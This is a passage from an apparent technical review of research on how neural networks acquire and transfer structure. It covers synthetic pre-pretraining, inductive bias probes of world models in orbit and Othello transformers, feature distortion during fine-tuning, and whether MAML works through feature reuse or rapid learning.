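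The rules for queues and stacks may explain the difference. A queue always contains the most recently added items, so a network can find its contents by counting how many items have been removed. With a stack, it has to match each removal to a particular earlier item, as in matching brackets. The gains were also concentrated on questions in which one answer leads to the next, and did not appear consistently on questions that compare separate facts. These contrasts are good evidence that the models transferred a specific skill.

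These results don't show that the skill is grammatical. The LSTMs learned Spanish equally well after training on nested or crossing pairs, and the best formal language in Hu and colleagues' experiments allows brackets to cross. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) tested the grammatical explanation by comparing two bracket languages with two rule-based tasks that have no grammar. Across models of different sizes, gains on general benchmarks did not consistently come with better grammatical judgement. The benchmark gains came only from first tasks that improved long-range retrieval.

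Retrieval is probably not the full explanation either. Hu and colleagues found that training on the copying language lowered the loss on verbatim retrieval from 3.393 to 3.341 but slightly raised the loss on ordinary English.

### Larger models and stronger baselines

The gains from abstract data have persisted in some larger models. Yamaguchi and colleagues trained models with 500 million to 7 billion weights. They tested crossing brackets in 12 combinations of text mixture and model size, up to 3 billion weights, and the average benchmark score rose by at least 0.6 points in nine of them. Starting with a phase of ordinary text instead had little effect, so extra training steps don't explain the gains. In longer training of a model with 3 billion weights, brackets reduced the text needed by at least 21 billion tokens.

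In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) first trained language models on grids of symbols in which a small random network repeatedly updates each cell according to its neighbours. After 164 million tokens of these grids, the models improved by up to 6 per cent and learned up to 1.6 times faster. The grids worked better than a first phase of 1.6 billion tokens of natural language.

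But these comparisons depend on the quality of the baseline. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) reproduced the grid experiment and found that grid training improved perplexity by 5.4 per cent. They then reduced the spread of the initial random values in the word embeddings from 1 to 0.02. Both models improved, but the one without grid training improved more, and the gap closed. Better settings for the control also removed the apparent advantage in the dispute over frozen language transformers.

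Stern and colleagues next chose the best of several initialisation schemes for each method. Brackets and grids still helped when the models had only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the advantage had disappeared by 1 billion. This is evidence that they provide a useful inductive bias when text is scarce. When total computation was fixed, including the first phase never gave a lower loss than training only on text, even if that meant repeating the same 100 million tokens. Stern and colleagues also cite a replication by Riazhskykh and colleagues (2026), who reproduced the benefit of crossing brackets under the original conditions but not consistently with other model sizes, tokenizers and languages.

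These findings do not directly contradict those of Yamaguchi and colleagues, who claim better benchmark scores, not a lower loss on text. But they used one initialisation scheme throughout, so it is unclear how much of their gain would remain against a better-tuned baseline.

Findings also differ on how long the effects last. Stern and colleagues found that models lost their ability on the synthetic data once they began training on text. Mixing synthetic data with text throughout training preserved the ability but did not significantly improve the models' predictions of natural language. Shinnick and colleagues found that stack-trained models kept their advantage on multi-step questions through billions of tokens of text. Inserting the stack data partway through gave smaller gains, and adding it after the text gave no gain on average.

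These results are compatible if the first task affects how a model learns from text, even though the model later forgets the task. The attention heads that Hu and colleagues found may be one way this happens, since a head can remain useful for English after the model has stopped predicting brackets well. Testing a model on its original synthetic task would therefore miss this lasting transfer.

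## Testing for a world model by fine-tuning

Accurate predictions on the training task don't show how a network makes them. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Newton later derived those ellipses from a law of force that also covers tides and falling objects. A network that predicts orbits well could be using something like Kepler's description or something like Newton's law. The difference should appear when the network has to learn something new from a few examples. Many rules fit a small dataset equally well, so the network's inductive bias determines which one it applies to new cases.

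Vafa and colleagues used this idea to test whether a network has a world model, meaning a representation of the states that generate the data that the network uses to make predictions. Their method, the inductive bias probe, involves fine-tuning the network itself, unlike a linear probe. They fine-tuned it on many small datasets and examined how it generalised from them.

### How the inductive bias probe works

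The state is the information about the past that determines what can happen next. In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing pieces on 64 squares and flipping some of their opponent's pieces. A network trained on Othello reads only the list of moves. The state is the board that results from those moves. The same moves in a different order can lead to the same board.

Vafa and colleagues build each dataset by giving every state a random label of 0 or 1 and picking 100 sequences of moves. They fine-tune a copy of the network on the labelled sequences, then record its predictions for other sequences. They repeat this with 100 datasets. If a state is missing from a dataset, no learner can infer its label, but a network that generalises by state should still make the same prediction for every sequence that leads to it.

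Two scores summarise the predictions:

R-IB = average of [m(x) = m(x′)] over pairs of inputs in the same state

D-IB = 1 − average of [m(x) = m(x′)] over pairs of inputs in different states

Here m(x) is a fine-tuned copy's prediction for input *x*. The bracket equals 1 if the two predictions agree and 0 if they don't, and the averages also run over all the copies. R-IB measures whether the network respects state, and D-IB whether it distinguishes between states.

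In a simple example, inputs *a* and *b* are in one state and *c* and *d* are in another. There is one dataset for each of the four ways to label the two states (00, 01, 10 and 11). A network that generalises by state always makes the same prediction for *a* and *b*, and for *c* and *d*, so its R-IB is 1. Inputs in different states get the same prediction in two of the four datasets (00 and 11), so the network's D-IB is 0.5.

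Suppose a second network wrongly groups *b* with *c* and *d*. Its predictions for *a* and *b* agree in two of the four datasets, and those for *c* and *d* agree in all four, so R-IB is 6/8, or 0.75. Of the pairs in different states, *ac* and *ad* agree in two datasets each, and *bc* and *bd* agree in all four. That makes 12 agreements out of 16, so D-IB is 1 − 12/16, or 0.25.

Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and an uninformative network would get 0. In this example, the formulas 2 × R-IB − 1 and 2 × D-IB do this.

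| Behaviour of the fine-tuned copies | R-IB | D-IB | R-IB, rescaled | D-IB, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalise by state | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Group *b* with *c* and *d* | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always predict 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Guess separately for each input | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The last two networks don't use the state at all, yet each gets a perfect score on one measure, so a high score on one measure means little without the score on the other.

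### Orbits without a law of gravity

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 20 billion tokens of planetary positions. Each of the 10 million training sequences came from a different simulated solar system with up to ten planets. On new systems, the network's R² (the share of variation its predictions explain) was above 0.9999. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the last position.

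In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer on 100 small datasets whose labels were linear functions of this state. Because the labels were continuous, the researchers compared the distances between the transformer's predictions with the distances between the predictions of an oracle, a simple predictor that receives the true state. The transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

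They then fine-tuned the model on the force vectors at 1 per cent of the points on the orbits of the eight planets in our solar system. It predicted the forces at the other points poorly. An oracle that averaged the forces from the two labelled examples with the most similar states predicted them well, so the labels were enough for a learner that already had the state.

In a larger test with 10,000 solar systems, the researchers fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of the force. They then used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on five samples of its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. The search returned a different wrong formula for each sample. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. The search recovered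 Newton's law all five times from the oracle's predictions.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But all five formulas describe the same fine-tuned network, with the same weights. They may differ because no short formula fits its predictions well, in which case the search can return almost any formula. Either way, the network did not generalise according to Newton's law. A transformer pretrained only on systems of two bodies with similar masses did no better.

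### Lattices and Othello

The orbit experiment compares the transformer with an oracle. The researchers' other experiments also include untrained networks, so readers can see what pretraining changed.

One of these experiments used a lattice, a line of up to five positions on which a walker can move left, right or stay put. The other used 20 million games of Othello. Vafa and colleagues tested transformers and four architectures that carry forward a running summary of the input: RNNs, LSTMs, Mamba and Mamba-2. The table gives the rescaled R-IB first and D-IB second.

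| Architecture | Lattice, untrained | Lattice, pretrained | Othello, untrained | Othello, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35, 0.75 | 0.57, 0.80 | 0.23, 0.99 | 0.63, 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46, 0.72 | 0.78, 0.92 | 0.44, 0.68 | 0.56, 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27, 0.74 | 0.48, 0.68 | 0.71, 0.84 | 0.70, 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26, 0.77 | 0.57, 0.87 | 0.30, 0.93 | 0.68, 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24, 0.79 | 0.62, 0.86 | 0.47, 0.90 | 0.65, 0.69 |

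On the five-position lattice, pretraining raised both scores in every architecture except the transformer, whose D-IB fell. The pretrained networks did better with fewer positions. In Othello, pretraining lowered D-IB in all five architectures. It left the transformer's R-IB almost unchanged, so by these measures the pretrained transformer generalised by board no better than an untrained one. Even so, more than 99 per cent of its top predictions were legal moves.

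The high D-IB of some untrained networks is weak evidence of a world model. The untrained RNN resembles the guesser in the toy example, which makes different predictions for different states because it makes different predictions for almost any two inputs.

The scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning data. Increasing it from 10 to 500 examples lowered the Othello transformer's R-IB from 0.86 to 0.58 and raised its D-IB from 0.36 to 0.85. The range of positions was also narrow. The researchers used 210 openings that all lead to the same board after ten moves, together with the shorter sequences within them, so that networks couldn't succeed just by recognising reordered moves.

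Other results in the same study favour the pretrained networks. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned them on three functions of the board: which colour has more pieces, whether black has more pieces in the top or bottom half, and whether black has more along the edges. The pretrained transformer reached accuracies of 95.6, 96.5 and 99.6 per cent, compared with 75.4, 85.5 and 96.7 per cent for one without pretraining. Pretraining helped all five architectures on all three tasks, so it left something in the networks that is useful for learning about the board.

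Vafa and colleagues argue that networks with better inductive bias scores also did better on these three tasks. They combined the two scores into the ratio R-IB ÷ (1 − D-IB) and report correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 between this ratio and accuracy, but they give only the sizes of the correlations, not their signs. Calculating the correlations from their published scores for all ten networks gives almost exactly the same sizes, but all three are negative, so networks with higher ratios tended to do worse. The untrained RNN strongly influences these correlations because its ratio is about 23 and no other exceeds 5, but the correlations are also negative among the five pretrained networks alone. These results therefore don't support using the ratio to predict how well a network will learn a new function of the board.

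### Grouping boards by their legal moves

If the networks don't generalise by board, Vafa and colleagues suggest that they may do something simpler and group together states with the same legal next moves. On the five-position lattice, the three middle positions all allow the same moves. Two different Othello boards can also have the same legal moves, and a network needs only those moves to do well at its training task at that moment.

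To test this, the researchers took pairs of inputs in different states and separated the pairs whose states have the same legal moves from the pairs whose states don't. If networks group states by legal moves, D-IB should be lower for pairs with the same legal moves. It was lower in every architecture, both on the lattice and in Othello. For the Othello transformer, it was 0.46 for pairs with the same legal moves and 0.63 for the others.

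The researchers also fine-tuned networks to output the full board. The networks often got some squares wrong, but the legal moves on the predicted board frequently matched those on the real one. The networks seemed to recover enough of the board to work out the next move.

This grouping is only a tendency, because the networks still distinguished many boards with the same legal moves. Such boards can allow different moves one turn later, so a network that keeps predicting legal moves accurately must either keep track of the differences or work them out again from the moves played so far. The grouping therefore describes how the networks generalise, and the board details it leaves out may still be in their activations.

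Studies have found that other Othello networks represent the board internally. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises earlier work on a transformer with 25 million weights that learned to predict legal moves. Linear probes could read the board from its activations. When researchers changed the activations along the directions the probes had found, the network's behaviour changed too, so it was using this information to choose its moves. The network could still fail to use that information when learning a new task.

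### How fine-tuning distorts features

Fine-tuning can itself make a network generalise badly. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, describe an effect they call feature distortion, in which fine-tuning changes features for inputs like those in the new dataset but leaves them nearly unchanged for other inputs.

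Suppose the right answer is x₁ + x₂, and a pretrained network already computes it with a feature b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ whose weights both equal 1. A new output weight *v*, which starts at 0, multiplies this feature. In all the fine-tuning examples, x₂ is 0.

If the experimenter freezes the feature, training raises *v* to 1, and the network is right for every input. If all the weights can change, *v* and b₁ grow together until their product is 1. The other weight, b₂, has no effect on the training examples, so it stays at 1. With very small steps, training keeps v² − b₁² at −1, so it ends with *v* at about 0.79 and b₁ at about 1.27. The network then computes x₁ + 0.79x₂, which fits the fine-tuning data perfectly but is wrong whenever x₂ is not zero.

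Kumar and colleagues proved a general version of this result for two-layer linear networks and tested the idea on image classifiers. On new images of the same kind as the fine-tuning data, full fine-tuning averaged 85.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.9 per cent for training a new output layer on frozen features. On images of a different kind, such as photographs after fine-tuning on sketches, frozen features did better, averaging 66.2 per cent compared with 59.3 per cent for full fine-tuning. Stopping fine-tuning early did not close this gap.

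Training the output layer first and then all the weights gave the best averages, 85.7 and 68.9 per cent. In the example above, this method would set *v* to 1 before b₁ could change. In one set of classifiers, it changed the features about a twentieth as much as ordinary fine-tuning did.

Feature distortion is mainly a problem when the pretrained features are good and the test inputs differ greatly from the fine-tuning data. Full fine-tuning did better on images that differed from the fine-tuning data when the difference was small or the pretrained features were weaker. So distortion can explain why a network with useful structure generalises badly, but applying that explanation to a particular network assumes that its pretrained features were good.

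### Fine-tuning as a damaging measurement

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, apply this objection to the orbit experiment. They argue that the transformer had encoded the physics and that fine-tuning destroyed it. Their alternative is a linear probe with the formula

ŝ = Wh + b

where *h* is the network's activations, ŝ is the predicted physical quantity at the next time step, and training adjusts only W and *b*. The same W has to work at every time step, so the probe has little capacity to learn the physics for itself.

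They repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size and tested it on 50 datasets from outside the training distribution. The table gives the correlation between predicted and true forces, along with the average percentage error.

| Method | Correlation | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 | 65.2 |
| Linear probe on frozen activations | 0.91 | 24.5 |
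| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 0.05 | 81.5 |

Force was clearly easier to read from the frozen activations than from the raw positions. Internò and colleagues used centred kernel alignment to compare the activations before and after fine-tuning. This measure is 1 if both sets of activations arrange the inputs in the same way and close to 0 if the arrangements are unrelated. It stayed near 1 in the early layers but fell below 0.2 in the deeper ones, where the weights had also changed most.

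The researchers also examined the neurons whose weights had changed most. The strongest correlation between any of these neurons and a planet's speed or distance fell by about 0.15, while the correlation with mass did not change. In the fine-tuning data, every star had the same mass and the forces covered a narrow range. They argue that training on such uniform data led the network to discard information about motion and rely on constants.

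They describe this as erasure, but a fall of 0.15 does not support so strong a claim. Information can also survive a large change in the arrangement of activations, as in the toy example, where the distorted feature still depends on both inputs. Fitting a new linear probe to the fine-tuned activations would test more directly whether force had become unreadable.

The gap between 0.91 and 0.05 also has other possible causes. Internò and colleagues list 10,000 training examples for the linear probe and say the probe data came from the pretraining distribution, which includes many star masses. They chose the probed layer by its performance on the 50 test sets, which favours the probe. They fine-tuned with a learning rate of 0.001, five times the rate that worked best for Vafa and colleagues. Damage to the earlier layers cannot explain the whole gap, because fine-tuning only the last layer leaves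 them intact and still gave a correlation of just 0.65. However, Vafa and colleagues also got poor force predictions with their better-tuned rate.

The claim that the probe recovered Newton's law is weaker still. The best formula from symbolic regression was 0.1/r² plus a sine term. A simpler candidate, 1/(1/r + 1.16), makes the force grow with distance, whereas gravity weakens.

Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it was. Internò and colleagues tested networks that still simulated a supernova poorly after training. Linear probes for the gas's internal energy reached a correlation of at most about 0.2, while full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71. They conclude that the network learned the quantity during fine-tuning, not before. Training a network from scratch on the same data would show how much of the 0.71 depended on pretraining.

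### Tokens and context length

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) accept that the original transformer did not learn Newtonian mechanics and trace the failure to its design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. Each token's embedding is random at the start of training, so the embeddings don't reflect which intervals are close together.

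Liu and colleagues tested whether training had fixed this in the released network. They fitted a linear probe to its token embeddings and obtained an R² of about 0.86 for both coordinates, so the network had learned only roughly where each interval lies. When they plotted the points of a circular orbit according to these embeddings, the circle broke up into four clouds. They argue that a network without an accurate map cannot calculate distances reliably, and therefore cannot calculate gravity. However, later layers could still work out positions, and a linear probe on the embeddings would miss this.

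To see what a good map requires, they trained small transformers on sine waves with different numbers of training tokens (*D*) and intervals (*V*). The error of the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^−1.15 × V^1.33

Ten times as much data divides the error by about 14, while ten times as many intervals multiplies it by about 21. The improvement slowed considerably in experiments with much more data, so the formula does not extend to the scale of the original network.

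Liu and colleagues next gave transformers the coordinates as continuous numbers. Small errors then accumulated, and some predicted orbits ended in the sun or went off to infinity. Adding noise to the training inputs made the predictions more stable. The resulting networks predicted orbits well but did not represent force accurately until the researchers also reduced the context length, the number of past positions the network can use.

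| Readable quantity | R² with 2 positions | R² with 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| Shape and direction of the ellipse | 0.9 | 0.998 |

They call the network with the short context Newtonian and the one with the long context Keplerian. The Keplerian network predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting a curve to many points reduces the effect of noise. Training a network to predict as well as possible can therefore lead it to fit ellipses rather than compute forces. Such a network may fail to generalise from forces but still have learned something systematic about orbits.

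The short context itself makes this result likely, though. In these simulations, the strength of the sun's gravity is always the same, so two positions are enough to estimate a planet's velocity and the force on it. A network that accurately predicts the next position from those two must compute something equivalent to acceleration. In the data of Vafa and colleagues, star masses ranged from 0.5 to 5 times the sun's. Two positions are not enough to determine the mass, so the method would need at least one more for that data.

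Liu and colleagues tested their frozen networks with linear probes and did not fine-tune them on forces, so it is unclear whether the Newtonian network would learn a new task about force from fewer examples than the Keplerian one.

### Readable, used, or available for learning

The three research groups use similar language about world models, but their experiments test different claims. The table compares the evidence from orbits and Othello.

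| Claim | Test | Orbits | Othello |
|---|---|---|---|
| The quantity is readable | Fit a linear probe to the frozen network | Force is largely readable | The board is readable |
| The network uses the quantity | Change it in the activations and check the predictions | No such test in either reply | Predictions changed |
| New learning draws on the quantity | Fine-tune on a little data and test on new inputs | Poor generalisation | Better than untrained networks on board tasks, but mixed inductive bias scores |

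A probe could read force from an orbit network that never uses it. A planet's acceleration is approximately its next position minus twice its current position plus its previous one, divided by the square of the time step. If the positions along one axis are 10, 12 and 13 and the time step is 1, the acceleration is 13 − 24 + 10 = −1. A linear probe can do this calculation if the activations encode all three positions linearly, even if the network found the next position by continuing an ellipse. The correlation of 0.91 is therefore good evidence that force is readable, but not that the network predicts orbits by calculating forces.

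Vafa et al. and Internò et al. could both be right about the orbit transformer. It may encode force in a readable form before fine-tuning, then lose that information or not use it when it learns from a few examples. In that case, it would lack a Newtonian inductive bias even though its activations had contained the force.

Feature distortion, like the spread-out circuit of the second addition network, can make a network adapt slowly even though it has the structure. If distortion raised the probability of slow adaptation in such a network from 0.1 to 0.3 in the earlier illustration, a slow result would lower the probability that the network has the structure from 50 per cent to about 43 per cent, instead of to 20 per cent.

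A useful next step would be to repeat the inductive bias probe with the method that worked best for Kumar and colleagues, which trains the new output layer first and then all the weights. If the orbit transformer generalised much better, that would be evidence that ordinary fine-tuning had distorted useful features. If it still did badly, distortion would be less likely, although the network might encode the state in a form that a linear output layer cannot use.

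*Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) fine-tunes planetary networks on 25 force labels per orbit for 1,000 steps and tests them on 424 other points. It then changes one physical parameter and tests the same networks again without further training. This control helps distinguish filling in gaps along a familiar orbit from learning a rule that still holds when the physics changes.

*MetaOthello* (2026) looks for shared structure without relying on fine-tuning, by training transformers on mixtures of Othello and related games. One variant keeps the rules but scrambles the tokens that stand for the squares, so a network could use one representation of the board for both games only by learning which tokens stand for the same square. Other variants change the rules, for example by removing captured pieces instead of flipping them. Comparing these cases can help distinguish a shared representation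 of the board from shared rules, which a single score for transfer between games would combine.

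## Meta-learned starting weights

Meta-learning trains a network to learn new tasks quickly. Ordinary pretraining does not have this goal. The orbit transformer, for example, learned to predict positions, and any benefit for later fine-tuning was a by-product. It is unsurprising if a meta-learned network learns a new task in one step, but it is still unclear what training changed inside the network to make this possible.

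Much of the research on this question concerns model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017). MAML learns only the starting weights and works with any architecture that learns by gradient descent. According to *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026), in-context adaptation has since become the main way large language models learn from a few examples.

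### The inner and outer steps

In the inner loop, MAML begins each task *i* with the shared starting weights θ and takes one or more steps of ordinary training on a few examples. A single step is

θ′ᵢ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ)

where Lᵢ is the loss on the task, ∇Lᵢ(θ) is its gradient and α is the learning rate of the inner loop. MAML then measures the loss of the adapted weights θ′ᵢ on new examples from the same task. The outer step changes the starting weights to reduce the sum of these losses over several tasks:

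θ ← θ − β∇ Σᵢ Lᵢ(θ′ᵢ)

Here β is the learning rate of the outer loop. The gradient is with respect to θ, the weights before adaptation, so computing it requires differentiating through the inner step.

A model with one weight, which predicts y = θx, is enough to show how this works. In task A, the right answer is y = 2x and the inputs are 1 and −1. In task B, the right answer is y = x and the inputs are 2 and −2. The inner step uses the positive input and the outer step uses the negative one. With squared error, both inputs of a task give the same loss:

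L_A(θ) = (θ − 2)² and L_B(θ) = 4(θ − 1)²

Let θ start at 0, with α and β both 0.1. The gradients are −4 for task A and −8 for task B, so the inner steps give θ′_A = 0.4 and θ′_B = 0.8. The loss falls from 4 to 2.56 on task A and from 4 to 0.16 on task B.

For any starting weight, the inner steps give θ′_A = 0.8θ + 0.4 and θ′_B = 0.2θ + 0.8. A small change in θ therefore changes θ′_A by 0.8 times as much and θ′_B by 0.2 times as much. The outer gradient includes these factors:

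2(0.4 − 2) × 0.8 + 8(0.8 − 1) × 0.2 = −2.56 − 0.32 = −2.88

The outer step moves θ from 0 to 0.288. Nearly all of this change comes from task A, because one inner step already almost solves task B.

Repeating the outer step eventually brings θ to 1.8. Ordinary training on both tasks together, with no inner step, would bring it to 1.2.

| Training method | Starting weight | Total loss before adaptation | Total loss after one inner step |
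|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint training | 1.2 | 0.80 | 0.416 |
| MAML | 1.8 | 2.60 | 0.128 |

MAML's starting weight does worse on the two tasks as it stands, but it is a better starting point for learning them. The two methods settle on different weights because the inner step makes faster progress on task B than on task A. If all the inputs had size 1, both methods would settle at 1.5. Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020), in *How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?*, proved more generally for linear regression that MAML has a substantial advantage over ordinary training only if some tasks are harder for gradient descent than others, and if the solutions to the hard tasks lie close together and far from those to the easy ones.

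### Rapid learning and feature reuse

The example has only one weight, so it has no representation separate from its output layer. In a deep network, researchers call the last layer the head and the layers below it the body. Finn and colleagues described MAML in two ways. It might build features that suit many tasks, so that fine-tuning mainly has to adjust the head. It might also find weights at which small changes greatly reduce the loss on a new task.

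*Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (Raghu, Raghu and colleagues, 2019) turned these descriptions into competing hypotheses. Under rapid learning, the starting weights allow a few steps to make large, useful changes to the representations in the body. Under feature reuse, the body already produces representations that suit the new task and hardly changes.

Starting weights can affect how fast a model adapts without containing any useful feature. For example, the model y = uvx, with weights u and v, can compute exactly the same functions as y = θx. If training changes only v, the gradient for v is u times the gradient for the product uv, and each change in v changes the product by u times as much. One step therefore changes the product nine times as much when u is 3 as when u is 1.

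In *When MAML Can Adapt Fast and How to Assist When It Cannot*, Arnold, Iqbal and Sha (2019) found that deeper networks adapted better under MAML even when a shallow network was enough for the tasks. Adding linear layers near the output also helped, although these layers do not let the network compute anything new. They propose that the upper layers learn to transform the gradients that reach the lower ones, which would make rapid learning possible.

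### Freezing the body during adaptation

Raghu and colleagues tested the hypotheses on image classification with very few examples. In a five-way one-shot task, the network sees one labelled image from each of five new classes and then classifies other images of those classes, so guessing gives 20 per cent accuracy. The images came from miniImageNet, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, with different classes for training and testing. The network had four convolutional layers and a head.

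The hypotheses differ only about the body, because the head has to change under either one. Each task assigns classes to the outputs arbitrarily, so the first output might stand for dogs in one task and aeroplanes in the next.

The researchers trained networks with MAML in the usual way, then froze some layers while the networks adapted to test tasks. With one example per class, accuracy was 46.9 per cent with no layers frozen and 46.3 per cent with all four convolutional layers frozen. With five examples per class, it was 63.1 and 61.0 per cent. Adapting the convolutional layers may therefore help slightly when there are five examples, but most of the accuracy does not depend on it.

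They also compared each layer's activations before and after adaptation using canonical correlation analysis, which gives 1 for identical representations and 0 for unrelated ones. Similarity was above 0.9 throughout the body and below 0.5 in the head. The pattern was the same when measured with centred kernel alignment, and in networks a third of the way through meta-training.

These tests do not show whether the inner loop has to change the body during meta-training for good features to develop. Raghu and colleagues therefore trained networks with a variant called ANIL (almost no inner loop), in which the inner loop changes only the head in both training and testing. The outer loop still trains all the weights. They then removed the head from ANIL networks at test time and classified each new image by how similar its features were to those of the labelled examples. This version, NIL (no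 inner loop), changes no weights for a new task. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Omniglot is a set of handwritten characters from many alphabets, and its tasks had 20 classes.

| Method | Omniglot, 1 example | Omniglot, 5 examples | miniImageNet, 1 example | miniImageNet, 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 93.7 | 96.4 | 46.9 | 63.1 |
| ANIL | 96.2 | 98.0 | 46.7 | 61.5 |
| NIL | 96.7 | 98.0 | 48.0 | 62.2 |

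ANIL also matched or beat MAML on three simulated control tasks. Feature reuse explains nearly all of the performance on these benchmarks, because a network performs about as well when none of its weights change as when all of them adapt. Raghu and colleagues limit their conclusion to standard benchmarks like these.

### An ordinary pretrained network with a simple classifier

If MAML mainly produces reusable features, ordinary pretraining might produce them too. In *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) combined all the meta-training classes into a single classification task and trained a 12-layer ResNet on it. They then froze the network and fitted a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to its features for each test task.

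On miniImageNet, this simple method reached 62.0 per cent accuracy with one example per class and 79.6 per cent with five. MetaOptNet, a strong meta-learning method that used the same architecture, reached 62.6 and 78.6 per cent. On tieredImageNet, a larger benchmark that keeps related classes together when separating training from test data, the simple method was ahead by 3.8 and 2.9 points. It also scored far above MAML's published results, but those came from a much smaller network.

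Raghu and colleagues, by contrast, had found that meta-learning produced better features than ordinary training. With one example and no head, their four-layer network scored 48.4 per cent after MAML training and 39.7 per cent after ordinary classification training. Untrained random features scored 32.9 per cent. The two studies used different networks, training settings and final classifiers, and any of these could explain the disagreement. Meta-learning may produce better features in a small network, but ordinary pretraining can produce equally good ones in a larger network.

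The benchmarks favour feature reuse because their training and test classes come from the same collection of images. Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego (2026), in *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?*, measured this effect in three methods that classify images by comparing features. Across eight datasets, pretraining on other classes from the same dataset raised accuracy by an average of 33.4 points over no pretraining, compared with 23.8 points for pretraining on different datasets. The gap between the two was only 2 points on miniImageNet, perhaps partly because one of the other datasets also contained everyday photographs. It was generally much larger for written characters and other specialised images.

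### Forcing the representation to change

Features that suit the training images may not suit very different ones. Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2020) therefore reversed ANIL in *BOIL* (body only update in inner loop), which keeps the head fixed during adaptation and changes only the body. Because the head cannot learn which output stands for which class, the body has to move each class's features to where the fixed head maps them to the correct output.

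The table shows accuracy in per cent for a 12-layer ResNet with five examples per class. Cars contains photographs of car models, and CUB contains photographs of bird species.

| Meta-training images | Test images | MAML | ANIL | BOIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet | miniImageNet | 68.5 | 68.5 | 70.5 |
| miniImageNet | tieredImageNet | 71.7 | 71.9 | 71.9 |
| miniImageNet | Cars | 43.5 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
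| Cars | Cars | 75.5 | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| Cars | miniImageNet | 34.4 | 35.0 | 45.9 |
| Cars | CUB | 35.9 | 35.1 | 43.3 |

BOIL did at most 2 points better than ANIL when the test images resembled the training images, and 5 to 11 points better when they came from a different domain. The gain was largest for networks trained on cars and tested on the varied images of miniImageNet, where features for telling cars apart are least likely to be enough.

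However, some of BOIL's advantage may come from how well the heads adapt. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their settings suit BOIL better than the other methods, but say BOIL still wins when each method has its own best settings. When their four-layer network was trained and tested on Cars, MAML scored 53.2 per cent and BOIL scored 75.2 per cent. Reducing the learning rate of MAML's head to a tenth raised its score to 68.7 per cent, closing about two thirds of the gap. The same change made MAML much worse on miniImageNet.

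When the four-layer network was trained on miniImageNet, ANIL scored 46.6 per cent on Cars and BOIL scored 50.6. But when the researchers removed ANIL's head and compared features directly, as in NIL, ANIL's score rose to 49.6 per cent without any change to the weights. Most of BOIL's lead here came from ANIL's poorly adapted head, not from unsuitable features. The larger gaps in the ResNet could have the same cause, and the same comparison would help to test this.

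### Tasks that require different features

Miranda, Wang and Koyejo (2021), in *Does MAML Only Work via Feature Re-use?*, changed the tasks instead of the algorithm. They generated functions from random networks whose lower layers varied more between tasks than the last layer did. A network learning these functions has to change its features but can keep its last layer nearly the same.

They measured the change in representation as 1 minus the similarity from canonical correlation analysis. Raghu and colleagues had found a change of about 0.1 on miniImageNet. The change was 0.36 with MAML training on 200 of the artificial functions, and 0.44 with an unlimited supply of sine waves. MAML can therefore produce starting weights from which the body changes considerably. But these experiments used fully connected networks instead of convolutional ones, so the tasks may not account for all of the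 difference. The measure also doesn't show whether the network needed to change its representations. Increasing the inner steps from 1 to 32 had little further effect on the representations or the error.

More recent work has not settled on one mechanism. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still attributes MAML's success to effective features. In *Meta-Learning for Physically-Constrained Neural System Identification* (2025), where networks learned to model physical systems, the best results came from freezing the encoder's first few layers and adapting the later ones, which combines reuse with some change to the representation. *Meta-learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification* (2026) reports that meta-learned weights adapted in fewer epochs than ordinary ones, but that this advantage shrank with larger networks and more fine-tuning data.

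*Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (Tenenbaum and McCoy, 2026) describes a case in which ordinary pretraining did not produce fast adaptation. The simplest tasks were to generate sequences that alternate between two symbols, such as "5 42 5 42", with a different pair for each task. Scores ranged from 0 to 1 and measured how well the generated sequences matched the correct ones. After one step on 100 examples, transformers with MAML starting weights scored 1.00. Transformers with random starting weights scored 0.06 after five steps, and those pretrained on the same data as the MAML networks scored below 0.1.

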